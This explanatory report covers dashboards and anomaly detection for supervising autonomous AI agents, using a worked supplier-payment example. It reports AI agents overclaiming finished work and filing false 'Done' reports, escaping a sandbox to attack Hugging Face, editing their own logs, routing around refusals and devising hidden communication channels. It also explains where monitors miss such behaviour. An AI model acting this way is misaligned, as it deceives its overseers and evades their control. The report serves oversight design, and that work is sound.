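# Supervisory dashboards for autonomous AI operations: what to display, how fast to alert, and why monitoring needs independent infrastructure

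## How an agent's actions are recorded, watched and stopped

An AI agent is a language model run in software that lets it act. It can run commands, edit files, query databases or send payments over many steps, often for hours, without a person approving each step. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an architecture that most agents share. The language model does the reasoning, a tool framework carries out the actions it requests, and a control loop returns the results to the model and collects its next request. Each request to act on something outside the agent is a tool call. The model produces only text, and the framework turns that text into a changed file or a bank transfer, so the framework is the obvious place to watch an agent and to stop it.

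A monitor is any program or model that reads records of an agent's behaviour and decides whether to raise an alert. A dashboard is the screen where a human supervisor sees the agents' state and can intervene.

This arrangement is much older than language models. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, developed the idea of supervisory control from the 1960s on, at first for remote manipulators whose operators faced long signal delays. A person sets a goal, a computer runs the control loop by itself, and the person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. Control-room operators at power stations and chemical plants work in much the same way, supervising automatic controllers that keep temperatures and pressures steady.

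Control-room monitoring relies on limits that engineers can write down, such as the safe range of a boiler's pressure, but an agent told to fix a bug may read files, compile code and run tests in an order that nobody specified. Chetan Arora, who works on software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He added that organisations are rolling out agents without clearly specifying what the agents may do.

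An agent on a live system has already changed that system by the time it reports back, so checking only the finished work, though simpler, is not enough. It is usually enough for a chatbot, because a person reads the answer before acting on it. The share of agents' tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or executing financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026). *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, adds that agents move fast and act across many systems at once, so a small mistake can spread through a whole workflow before anyone looks at the output.

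An imaginary company has 200 agents that check suppliers' invoices and queue the payments. Each agent makes 60 tool calls an hour, so together they make 288,000 a day. Every 15 minutes the company releases the queued payments to its bank, and after that nobody can recall them. If an accountant reconciled the books once a day, an agent could repeat the same error in 96 releases before the accountant found it.

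### One tool call, from action to stop

Suppose a fraudster sends this company an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's but lists a new account number. At 10:04 an agent reads it, finds that the amount matches an order, and makes a tool call that queues a payment of €18,400 to that account.

The call leaves two records. The agent's software adds an entry to the trace, the ordered record of the agent's steps. The payment system adds its own entry to an environment log, a record written by a system the agent acts on. A monitor then reads one or both. It may be a fixed rule that looks for changed account numbers, or a second language model that judges whether the step fits the task. At 10:06 the monitor raises an alert. A supervisor in accounts opens it at 10:09, compares the number with the supplier's file and decides to hold the payment. The hold takes effect at 10:11, so the 10:15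 release goes to the bank without the €18,400 payment.

The supervisor had to choose the right kind of stop. The Indian Express lists several: blocking a proposed action before it runs, pausing the agent, revoking its access to tools, or passing the decision to a human reviewer. Pausing the agent at 10:11 would not have stopped the payment, which was already in the queue and would have gone out without further action by the agent.

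A company could also run the monitor before the action. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes observation events, which report what the agent is doing and let the operation proceed, from decision events, which hold the operation until the monitors have responded. Recording an action before it happens does not control it by itself, because software configured only to observe will log the request and let it through. Most tools now sold for this purpose only observe, if *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) is right that they collect logs and traces for later inspection and do not influence the agent while it runs.

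AI companies also monitor their own internal agents after the fact, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. A separate model reviews transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious activity, then human reviewers assess the flags and decide how to respond. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has described an arrangement in which a model instead reviews each proposed action before it runs and pauses the evaluation if the action looks harmful. The Indian Express reports that METR also listed ways this could fail: the action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or get past it, or a human reviewer may wrongly clear an action that the monitor caught.

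People can also fail to stop a problem after software has alerted them to it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool had alerted staff on 27 June to a port sweep (a systematic search for open network connections) inside the research environment. Responders traced it to the evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

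Passi and Singh divide effective oversight into adequate knowledge of what a system can do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it, and timely intervention. The June responders had seen the activity and could apparently have stopped it, but they seem not to have known what these agents might do next.

### Is the stop fast enough?

The clock times in the payment example give three intervals. Alert latency, the time from the start of the anomalous action until an alert reaches a person or program able to stop it, was two minutes. Response time, from the alert until the stop takes effect, was five minutes. Time to harm, from the start of the action until damage that nobody can undo, was eleven minutes, because the queue left at 10:15.

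The stop works when alert latency plus response time is shorter than the time to harm. Here the two totaled seven minutes, and the time to harm was eleven. If the agent had queued the same payment at 10:12, the stop would have failed even with the monitor and supervisor performing just as well. The alert would have arrived at 10:14 and the money would have gone at 10:15, before the supervisor opened the message.

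OpenAI's targets since the incident show how much these numbers depend on the work. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Teams that receive an urgent page then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. The payments company would make four releases to the bank in that hour. The first 30 minutes start when the activity surfaces, so any time the monitor needs to notice it is added to the hour.

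### Records from the agent's own software

A monitor can read two kinds of records, which differ in who writes them. The first kind comes from the agent's side and consists of the trace, the chain of thought (the reasoning text a model produces before it acts or answers) and the agent's own status reports. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes how developers build this logging into the software that runs the agent, through hooks, wrappers and tracing functions. There it can directly capture things no outside system sees, such as the model's instructions and the tool it chose.

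How much of this the trace records depends on how it is configured. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, is still developing one for agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* require the names of the operation and the model's provider, and call for the agent's name and identifier where these are available. The model's system instructions and the chat history it received are opt-in, so they are recorded only if the company chooses to include them. A company could therefore follow the format and have a trace that shows an agent was working at 10:04 but doesn't include the invoice text it was working from.

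The agent's own account of its work is the weakest of these records. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, using files that fit within each model's context window. It compared the agents' final reports with their recorded tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as touched. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. Most of these explicitly claimed a complete review, and the rest did not mention the untouched files.

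The first figure comes directly from the tool-call record. The second calls for a little more caution because a language model sorted the reports. Even so, the unfinished work was visible in the trace but not in the reports, and a status column that agents fill in themselves would have shown most of these jobs as finished. Many agents handed part of the work to subagents, whose activity the vendors' programs store in different ways, so the researchers had to gather those records before they could count anything.

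A model's chain of thought is harder to check than its claims about files, because no tool call confirms or refutes a stated reason. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the chain of thought left out what had actually led to the model's answer.

Even a complete trace records only events that involve the agent's software. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a constructed example. An attacker asks an agent to write a script and schedule it with cron, the part of a Linux system that runs jobs at set times. An hour later, after the agent has exited, cron runs the script, which opens a connection that gives the attacker a command line on the machine. The trace includes the request and the scheduling, but not the script running or the connection opening, because the agent's software took no part in either.

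### Records from the systems it acts on

The second family of records is environment logs, which networks, login services, databases and host machines keep of the activity that reaches them. These logs record an agent's effects whether or not the agent reports them. The agent often can't edit them, which matters because some agents have tried to alter their own records. The alert that led OpenAI to the July intrusion came from environment logs, when a security tool detected unusual calls on 19 July to identity services, which manage logins and permissions. Hugging Face had already found the break-in itself and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents.

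Environment logs also show whether a reported success was real. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". Anyone looking at the repository could have seen that the work had gone to a branch in the main repository, while the pull request it was meant to update tracked a different branch in the contributor's own copy.

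These logs do not record why an agent took an action. Bao and colleagues point out that writing to cron's schedule file can be harmless or hostile depending on the request that prompted it, and the host machine's log does not include the request. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues note that system events alone cannot distinguish an agent writing a data analysis script from a compromised agent writing an attack script.

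For the €18,400 payment, the records divide as follows.

| Record | Written by | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status message | The model | The agent's claim that it checked the invoice | Whether it compared the account number |
| Chain of thought | The model | The reasons the agent gave for accepting the invoice | Any reason it did not write down |
| Tool-call trace | The agent's software | The steps it took before it queued the payment | What happens to the payment in the queue |
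| Payment log | The payment system | The amount, the destination and the login used | The invoice text that led to the payment |
| Network log | The company's network | Which machines the agent contacted | The purpose of the contact |

Investigators can reconstruct the most when they combine an agent's logs with the platform's. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions by matching the agent's logs from a code sandbox it had used against the platform's own logs, according to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

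AgentSight, which Zheng and colleagues built, reads the traffic between agent and model, monitors the operating system, and matches the two while the agent runs. It links a program to a model response when the program descends from the agent's process, starts within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the response, or uses a filename or command from it. The average slowdown in their tests was 2.9%.

This method misses the delayed cron job, which starts an hour later and does not descend from the agent. AgentLoupe instead labels each file the agent writes, and any program that later opens the file inherits the label. In its developers' test, it traced the attacker's connection back to the original request and slowed tasks by up to 8%. The evidence so far is two cases that the developers set up themselves, and they have not measured how often the labels produce false links or miss real ones.

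### How much the monitor reads

Coverage is the share of agent activity that a monitor examines, and it is usually well below 100 percent. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank would find it impractically expensive to store and process a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool use by its agents, and that other companies would hold some of the data. They point to network security, where analysts learned to sample traffic, for instance by logging one packet in a thousand.

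Sampling at that rate would suit the payments company poorly. Its monitor would read 288 of the 288,000 daily calls, so a single fraudulent payment would have a 99.9% chance of going unread. Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend monitoring most heavily where the stakes are highest, which suits the company far better. It could read every call that queues a payment and sample the rest.

An overall coverage figure can hide a gap like this. OpenAI was already monitoring chains of thought before July 2026, but mainly when its staff used coding agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in research workloads, which OpenAI monitored much less. OpenAI now says it aims to extend this monitoring to every workload in which a model has access to tools.

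## What the dashboard should show

When the supervisor in accounts opened the alert at 10:09, six minutes remained before the payment left for the bank. In that time the company's 200 agents would make about 1,200 more tool calls, far too many to read. Even one agent writes too fast to follow. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while an adult reads about five.

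A supervisor's dashboard has to leave out almost all the available information, so its designer should start from the questions the supervisor must answer: what each agent is doing and on whose authority, whether it is within its limits, which of its upcoming actions can't be undone, how old the information is, and how to stop the agent.

*Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on in a changing system, into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the job, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a payments supervisor perceives that an agent has queued an €18,400 payment, understands that the account is not the supplier's usual one, and projects that the money will leave at 10:15. According to Endsley, attention and working memory limit how much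 of this a person can do. If the screen shows only the amount and the new account number, the supervisor has to remember the old number and the bank timetable, both of which the software could have displayed.

An operator who notices a problem with a payment also needs a way to hold it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. The stop control should therefore be on the same screen as the information, although it is not part of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

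### What the agents are doing, and how old the news is

The supervisor needs to see each agent's task and its limits. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes a life cycle in which a person sets the agent's scope, context and objectives before launch. The dashboard should keep that text next to the agent's current step. A supervisor can check a step against "Check invoices from existing suppliers, queue payments up to €25,000, do not change supplier records", but not against a status label such as "Accounts agent 117: busy".

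The dashboard in *AlphaLab* (2026), a system whose agents run machine-learning experiments, is built to track progress. It sorts experiments into nine columns that run from "to implement" to "done" and "cancelled", and each card shows the experiment's name, hypothesis, latest result, worker and job number. This is enough for a researcher who wants to know which experiment is ahead, but someone supervising payments also needs to know what the worker is allowed to do.

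"Busy" is also too coarse for a status. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a common format in which agents report their state to a server that feeds dashboards. They split the state into five parts:

- lifecycle, such as idle, busy, paused or crashed
- health, such as degraded or blocked by a provider's rate limit
- task, such as working or awaiting approval
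- floor, which is the agent's turn to speak in a conversation with other agents
- governance, which covers restrictions such as quarantine

An agent can be busy, degraded and under quarantine at the same moment, and one coloured dot cannot show that.

Much of this information comes from the agent itself, and agents' accounts of their own work are often wrong, as Smyth and colleagues found with the file reviews. The protocol also lets other components report on an agent. If an agent reports that it is healthy but its peers record repeated timeouts when calling it, the server keeps both reports, and the dashboard should highlight the disagreement. If a guardrail or an operator quarantines an agent, the quarantine stays in force whatever the agent reports about itself.

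Every entry also needs to show its age, because missing records are ambiguous. Gosmar and colleagues point out that a record may be missing because nothing happened, because the software sampled it out, or because the agent has stopped running. Their protocol relies on heartbeats, regular signals whose absence counts as an alert. In their example, an agent due to send a signal every 10 seconds sends nothing for 25, and the server marks it unreachable. The dashboard still shows the agent's last known task but labels it stale, so that a supervisor who reads "checking invoice" doesn't assume the agent is still doing it.

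The dashboard should show the time of the newest record from each source, because a screen that refreshes often can still show old data. The leaderboard in *AlphaLab* refreshes every 10 seconds, and the ParallelPilot dashboard about every 2.5 seconds. Either would be quick enough for payments that leave every 15 minutes. But if the log behind the screen has stopped, the screen can keep redrawing an hour-old record. Showing the time for each source lets a supervisor see, for instance, that the agent's trace is current while the view of the payment queue is nine minutes old.

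An agent can be running without making progress. Under the protocol, it may send a counter with each heartbeat and increase it whenever it finishes a step. If the counter doesn't increase for too long during a task, the server marks the agent as stalled. Tasks that wait by design, such as those that need a person's approval, are exempt.

The dashboard should show the monitor's own status, since a screen without alerts looks the same whether the agents are behaving or the monitor has crashed. Gosmar and colleagues have monitoring agents send heartbeats like any other agent. If a monitor's heartbeats stop, they recommend treating the gap as an event, for example by cutting the permissions of the agents it was watching until it returns. A heartbeat shows only that the monitor is running, so the dashboard should also show what share of each type of action the monitor reads. "Payment calls read: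 100%. Other calls read: 2%" is more useful to the supervisor than one average.

### Whether an agent is within its authority

A supervisor can easily confuse what an agent is allowed to do with what it needs to do. The dashboard should show side by side the permissions the agent received at launch, those it holds now, and those it has used. If the lists differ, the supervisor should be able to see who approved the change.

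The dashboard should take each agent's permissions from the login service, because a list typed in at launch would miss later changes. Permissions tend to grow, and no single addition looks like an incident. Chetan Arora, a researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that an agent can gain access to more tools and systems without anyone reassessing whether its original task still calls for them. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), agents may also choose their own tools and sources while running, and subagents may join after testers have certified the system, so that the running system differs from the one tested.

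The dashboard should show refused requests, but what an agent does after a refusal matters more than the number of refusals. A count alone would mislead because agents routinely run into locked files and expired passwords, and most of these refusals don't indicate a problem. In Arora's example, an OpenAI agent compiling public data on medical spending could not get into the Australian Medicare website by one route, so it tried another. He argues that the monitoring system should have treated this sequence as a warning sign.

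When an agent is refused an action and then tries another way, the two events may sit in different logs, so the software has to connect them. Suppose a payments agent asks to change a supplier's account number and the supplier database rejects the request. Ten minutes later, the agent writes the new number into a spreadsheet that the database imports every night. One log shows a refusal and the other an ordinary file edit, and neither looks alarming alone. The dashboard should show them as one item, "refused, then tried another way", with the target and both routes.

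Contact between agents is harder to draw, because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of agents. Gosmar and colleagues calculate it as n(n−1)/2, which gives 15 links for 6 agents and 1,225 for 50. The payments company's 200 agents have 19,900 possible links, too many for anyone to read in a diagram. The screen can instead show only contacts that the task does not call for, and group agents that exchange messages or act on the same target.

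A display fed by the agents' official message channel shows only the messages they send there. In May and June 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents in an evaluation devised their own way to communicate, according to The Indian Express. Network and file-access logs are more likely to reveal such a channel.

### Actions nobody can undo, and the stop control

At the level of projection, the most useful entry is a list of actions that are still reversible but soon won't be. Each needs a deadline and a consequence, such as "€18,400 to a new account, leaves at 10:15". The deadline should be when the damage becomes permanent, which may be well after the agent has acted. A deleted file, for example, may be recoverable until its last backup expires. An email can't be reversed once the agent sends it, so the supervisor can only catch it if the software holds it first.

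The Agent Status Protocol has a task state for work awaiting a person's approval, but no standard field for when an action becomes irreversible. A company adopting the protocol would have to add that field. It would also have to keep the list of queued payments separate from the agents' status, because a queued payment no longer depends on the agent.

The stop control needs a label that states its scope. Under the protocol, a paused agent accepts no new work, a draining agent finishes its current work and accepts nothing more, and a sandboxed agent works with reduced permissions. None of these states recalls a queued payment, and a draining agent could still add another. An operator can also revoke the credential an agent uses to report to the status server, but that stops only the reports, and the agent may keep working unseen.

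If the button were marked only "Stop", the supervisor would have six minutes to work out what it stops and what keeps running. "Pause agent 117 (queued payments still go out)" takes longer to read but is much harder to misuse. The button should also show confirmation from the system that carried out the order, since a click proves only that someone asked for a stop.

### Four behaviours that monitoring tends to miss

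Arora named four kinds of behaviour that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss. The list is based on expert judgement, not measurement, but each item shows what a display would need.

Slow, persistent attempts don't trigger alarms based on hourly rates. Suppose an agent asks once a day to change a supplier's account number and the database refuses every time. An alarm set to five refusals an hour would never fire, although 30 refusals would accumulate in a month. The record of refused attempts reveals this pattern if it counts refusals by target over weeks and does not reset when a new session starts. A supervisor working against a 15-minute deadline is poorly placed to look for such a pattern. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, which examines aggregate data over days or weeks. The monthly count fits better in a weekly review, as part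 of systemic oversight.

Coordination between agents is visible only when their actions are viewed together. If forty agents each queue a €450 payment to the same account, and the company checks only payments above €500, €18,000 leaves the company unchecked. The display of contact between agents should therefore total their actions on each shared target, even if no messages between them have been found.

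An agent may also edit its own activity logs. The Indian Express reports that about a fifth of the agents in the Hugging Face attack attempted this. A dashboard that reads only those logs would show the edited version. To expose an edit, the dashboard can compare the logs with another system's records. For example, if the payment system recorded 61 payments and the agents' logs show 60, the dashboard can display the unmatched payment. This works as long as the agent cannot also change the payment system's records.

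The hardest case is when an agent uses an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended, because every permission check succeeds. For example, an agent allowed to write a reference line on each payment could use that line to send customer data to an outsider. If the dashboard shows the stated task beside the action's content and destination, a supervisor may notice the misuse, but someone still has to judge whether the action fits the task. The dashboard has no rule to apply if nobody has written down what the reference line is for.

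### Three recent designs and their tests

The Agent Status Protocol paper includes a reference dashboard with twelve imaginary agents. A strip across the top has one segment for each agent, coloured by lifecycle state, followed by totals. A table below it sorts the agents by how much attention they need. An unreachable agent comes first, with its last known task marked as stale, followed by a quarantined agent that has lost the floor (its turn to speak). Each row gives the agent's lifecycle, health, task and floor states and the age of its last heartbeat. A panel to the right shows which agent is speaking in a conversation and which are waiting, with a stream of recent events underneath. Every state has a text label as well as a colour.

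Sorting by attention suits a supervisor with 200 agents, but the payments company should change the order so that a suspicious payment leaving in six minutes ranks above a silent agent with nothing in the queue. The protocol bars prompts, outputs and user data from its messages so that the status server doesn't become a second store of sensitive material. The supervisor would therefore have to open another system to read the invoice. Gosmar and colleagues present the protocol as a working draft and the dashboard as an illustration with invented data, and they report no test with users.

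ParallelPilot is a tool for programmers who run several coding agents at once. Its designers at Microsoft Research first interviewed 14 developers who already worked this way, most of them with two to four sessions open. The developers watched for spinners to stop and spread windows over several monitors, but still found agents that had been waiting for an answer. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification.

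The tool adds a planning screen and a dashboard to the programmer's usual software. The dashboard sorts tasks into "Done", "Running Now" and "Next". A card for each running task shows the files the agent has touched and a one-line summary of its activity. If the agent needs an answer, the card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question. The programmer then opens the agent's terminal from the card and replies there.

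Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers at their company. Each developer worked on two small software projects for up to 20 minutes, one with ParallelPilot and one with an ordinary coding assistant. Each project had six tickets, or small programming jobs. The researchers varied the order and which tool went with which project, and collected ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
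|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first five differences were statistically significant, and the last two were not. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest gain in control, but the contrast with the large gain in awareness is striking. Interviews suggest the contrast arose because participants knew when to look at an agent but not necessarily what was wrong with its work, and because some had lost the familiarity that came from checking each session by hand. One participant was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely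 when the tool displayed a plan. Nine of the 16 saw no difference between the setups in how easy the agents' output was to verify.

The results apply only partly to the payments supervisor. Participants used the planning screen and the dashboard together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The tasks were short, and the developers did not have to review or merge the code. The test also measured whether people kept ordinary work moving, not whether they could catch an agent doing something harmful.

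*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) displays agents as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Opening a desk shows the agent's activity, task, files and debugging messages. The activity has several views, including a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls, a timeline of where the agent spent its time, and the raw terminal output. A person can interrupt the agent's current turn with a new instruction or edit its task. A second language model can check the work against the task and send the agent back to fix what is missing.

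In the user study, eight people answered questions about recorded agent runs, such as how the agent had divided its time and which files it had produced. They used AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the existing dashboard. Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the existing dashboard, though a single score of 50% accounts for part of that gap. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. Because the runs were over, participants did not have to notice problems as they arose or stop an agent in time. Zhao and colleagues list experiments with live human steering as future work.

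Neither user study planted any of Arora's four behaviours, so neither tested whether a supervisor would catch them on these screens. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices for military command systems, warn that an operator's presence does not by itself prove oversight. They did not assess whether people can supervise such systems, partly because that requires studies with human subjects, which their review did not cover.

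### How much to put on the screen

The evidence is mixed on transparency, which is how much of a system's state and reasoning the display reveals. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants did extra tasks that made them attend to the surrounding situation and to the assessment of possible trajectories. They reported more effort but less frustration, and thought they had performed better. Those who interacted with the scores for each trajectory, instead of only looking at them, tended to report more mental demand and frustration and to feel less successful.

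*Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) compared ways of displaying large groups of robots. Showing each group as a whole gave operators better transparency than showing every robot. Workload depended on both the display and the software that controlled the robots, and clutter had both good and bad effects. One explanation in the study is that hiding the individual robots may have reduced stress by making it harder to see how fast the group was changing. This should concern dashboard designers, because a supervisor may be calm only because the display leaves them poorly informed.

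Neither experiment involved language-model agents. The AgentGUI study, which is closer to that setting, shows that arranging information differently can lower the workload without removing any of it. Its two dashboards offered the same categories of information, but people worked faster and reported less effort with one of them.

Designers usually recommend a short overview with detail on demand. The cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends this in *AGENTOPS05-BP05 Create workflow-specific dashboards for operational health*. Each dashboard should have a health summary at the top and key measurements and recent events below, in the same layout throughout so that operators learn it once. Each warning should link directly to the runbook, the written instructions for that kind of failure. AWS also suggests reviewing dashboards about every three months, because outdated ones show steps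 that no longer exist and omit new ones. This is a vendor's guidance, and the page reports no experiment to support it.

ParallelPilot applies the same idea to its records, keeping the raw log, a medium-length account of each session and a brief summary, which the programmer reads first. The study's weak results on control show the risk of reading only the summary. A supervisor who reads "invoice matches order" will probably approve the payment, but the fraud is visible only in the account number. Long and colleagues recommend pairing the overview with an easy way back to the underlying evidence. For payments, the alert should show the two account numbers as soon as it opens, so the supervisor doesn't have to search the trace.

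Even a clear warning can fail. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 56% accepted malicious code from an agent even though a monitor had displayed a warning. Many said they hadn't dwelt on the alert. How many alerts a person can take seriously is a separate question, but showing the evidence with a warning at least gives the reader something to check.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

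For some systems the supervisor's abilities will be a legal matter. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

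- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article doesn't specify an alert time or a particular screen, but some of its wording bears on the design. A "safe state" requires more than stopping the agent, since pausing agent 117 while its fraudulent payment stays in the queue would hardly qualify. If a person must be able to reverse an output that becomes permanent at 10:15, the display has to show it before then.

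These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as machinery, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Annex III does not list paying suppliers, so the imaginary company's agents would probably fall outside Article 14.

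### The screen for the payments example

At 10:09 the top line of the company's dashboard might read "200 agents, 198 working normally, 1 silent, 1 with an alert." Agent 117 is first in the list because its payment has the nearest deadline. When the supervisor opens that entry, the screen shows the following:

| Question | Entry at 10:09 | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| What is the agent doing? | Queued €18,400 at 10:04; now checking another invoice | Payment system, trace |
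| On whose authority? | Accounts manager set the task. Login may queue payments up to €25,000 and may not change supplier records | Task record, login service |
| Is it within its limits? | Amount matches the order. Account number differs from the supplier's file; both numbers appear here, with a link to the invoice | Payment system, supplier's file |
| Has it worked around a refusal? | No refused attempts in 30 days | Login service, supplier database |
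| Are other agents involved? | No contact with other agents; no other payments to this account | Network log, payment system |
| What will soon be permanent? | €18,400 leaves for the bank at 10:15, in 6 minutes | Payment queue |
| How old is this information? | Last heartbeat 4 seconds ago; payment queue read 10 seconds ago | Time of each record |
| Is the monitor working? | Running; has read 100% of today's payment calls and 2% of other calls | Monitor's heartbeat, call counts |
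| How can the supervisor stop it? | Hold this payment / Hold the whole 10:15 release / Pause agent 117 (queued payments still go out) | Payment system, agent platform |

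## How anomalies are detected, and what speed costs in false alarms

In the payments example, software had to pick one call out of the day's 288,000 before the supervisor could open an alert. The detector might have been a fixed rule that checks each action separately, a statistical test that tracks how often something happens, or a language model that reads a whole sequence of steps. A rule can raise an alert after one action, while a statistical test may need a hundred. Engineers can make any of these detectors react sooner, but doing so produces more false alarms.

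### Fixed rules on single actions

A rule compares the details of a tool call with limits set in advance. For the €18,400 payment, the software compares the destination account in the call with the one in the supplier's file and raises an alert if they differ. This takes a fraction of a second, so the rule can run before the payment joins the queue. Rules are also easy to test, because the same call always produces the same result.

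A rule misses whatever its writer didn't foresee, as well as actions that do harm only in combination. For example, forty payments of €450 to one account would each pass a €500 limit. The account-number rule also raises the same alert for fraud and for every supplier that legitimately changes banks.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how such alerts affected users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. By default it may read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands there. Anything else, such as a network call, needs the user's permission. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 went beyond these limits.

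Such requests are often for mundane network calls or simple scripts, and users grew tired of these false alarms. Some turned the limits off altogether. A sizable minority wrote exceptions that allowed every command beginning with "python", which let an agent do almost anything by writing it as Python code.

OpenAI kept the sandbox and sent the permission requests to a second model, which bases its decisions on what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely effect of the action. It approved 713 of the 720 requests. After four of the seven denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. People were therefore interrupted three times, instead of 720 times under the rule alone.

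The company tested the reviewer on artificial cases, since real traffic contains few dangerous ones. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of actions that aimed to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data and were prompted by instructions an attacker had hidden in material the agent read. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the rate for these attacks to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional missed actions too minor to deny.

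The reviewer never saw the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. An agent that hid its intentions could do damage there, or write a permission request that looks harmless. Trębacz and colleagues recommend other kinds of monitoring for these cases, including chain-of-thought monitoring.

### Statistical tests for a changed rate

Sometimes actions are suspicious only in aggregate. Suppose the payments company's systems normally refuse 2% of an agent's calls for routine reasons. If the agent starts looking for a way around a restriction, the share might rise to 10%. Each refusal looks the same in both situations, so a rule that checks one call at a time can't detect the change.

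The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up weak evidence of this kind. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control, where inspectors needed to know when a machine had started to produce more defective parts. After each call, the software updates a score:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + wₜ), where wₜ = ln(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₀ is the probability of the latest result if the agent is working normally, and p₁ is its probability if the refusal rate has risen to 10%. The score S starts at zero, and the software raises an alert when S reaches a threshold, h.

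A refused call adds ln(0.10 / 0.02), or 1.61 points, to the score. An accepted call adds ln(0.90 / 0.98), or about −0.085 points. While the agent works normally, the score loses 0.051 points per call on average, so it stays near zero apart from brief rises. Once the refusal rate reaches 10%, the score gains an average of 0.084 points per call and climbs towards the threshold. Because the score can't fall below zero, weeks of normal behaviour can't lower it so far that a later problem takes longer to detect.

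### Why fewer false alarms mean a later alert

The company has to choose the threshold, h. After the change, the score rises 0.084 points per call, so it reaches h after about h / 0.084 calls. If h is 9.2, that takes about 109 calls. Each agent makes one call a minute, so the alert comes almost two hours after the change.

A lower threshold would bring the alert forward, but ordinary refusals sometimes cluster by chance, and a small cluster would then be enough to set off a false alarm. The average number of calls between false alarms is at least eʰ, where e is about 2.718. Raising h therefore lengthens the delay in proportion, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially. Putting the two together gives the approximate trade-off:

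delay in calls ≈ ln(average calls between false alarms) / information gained per call

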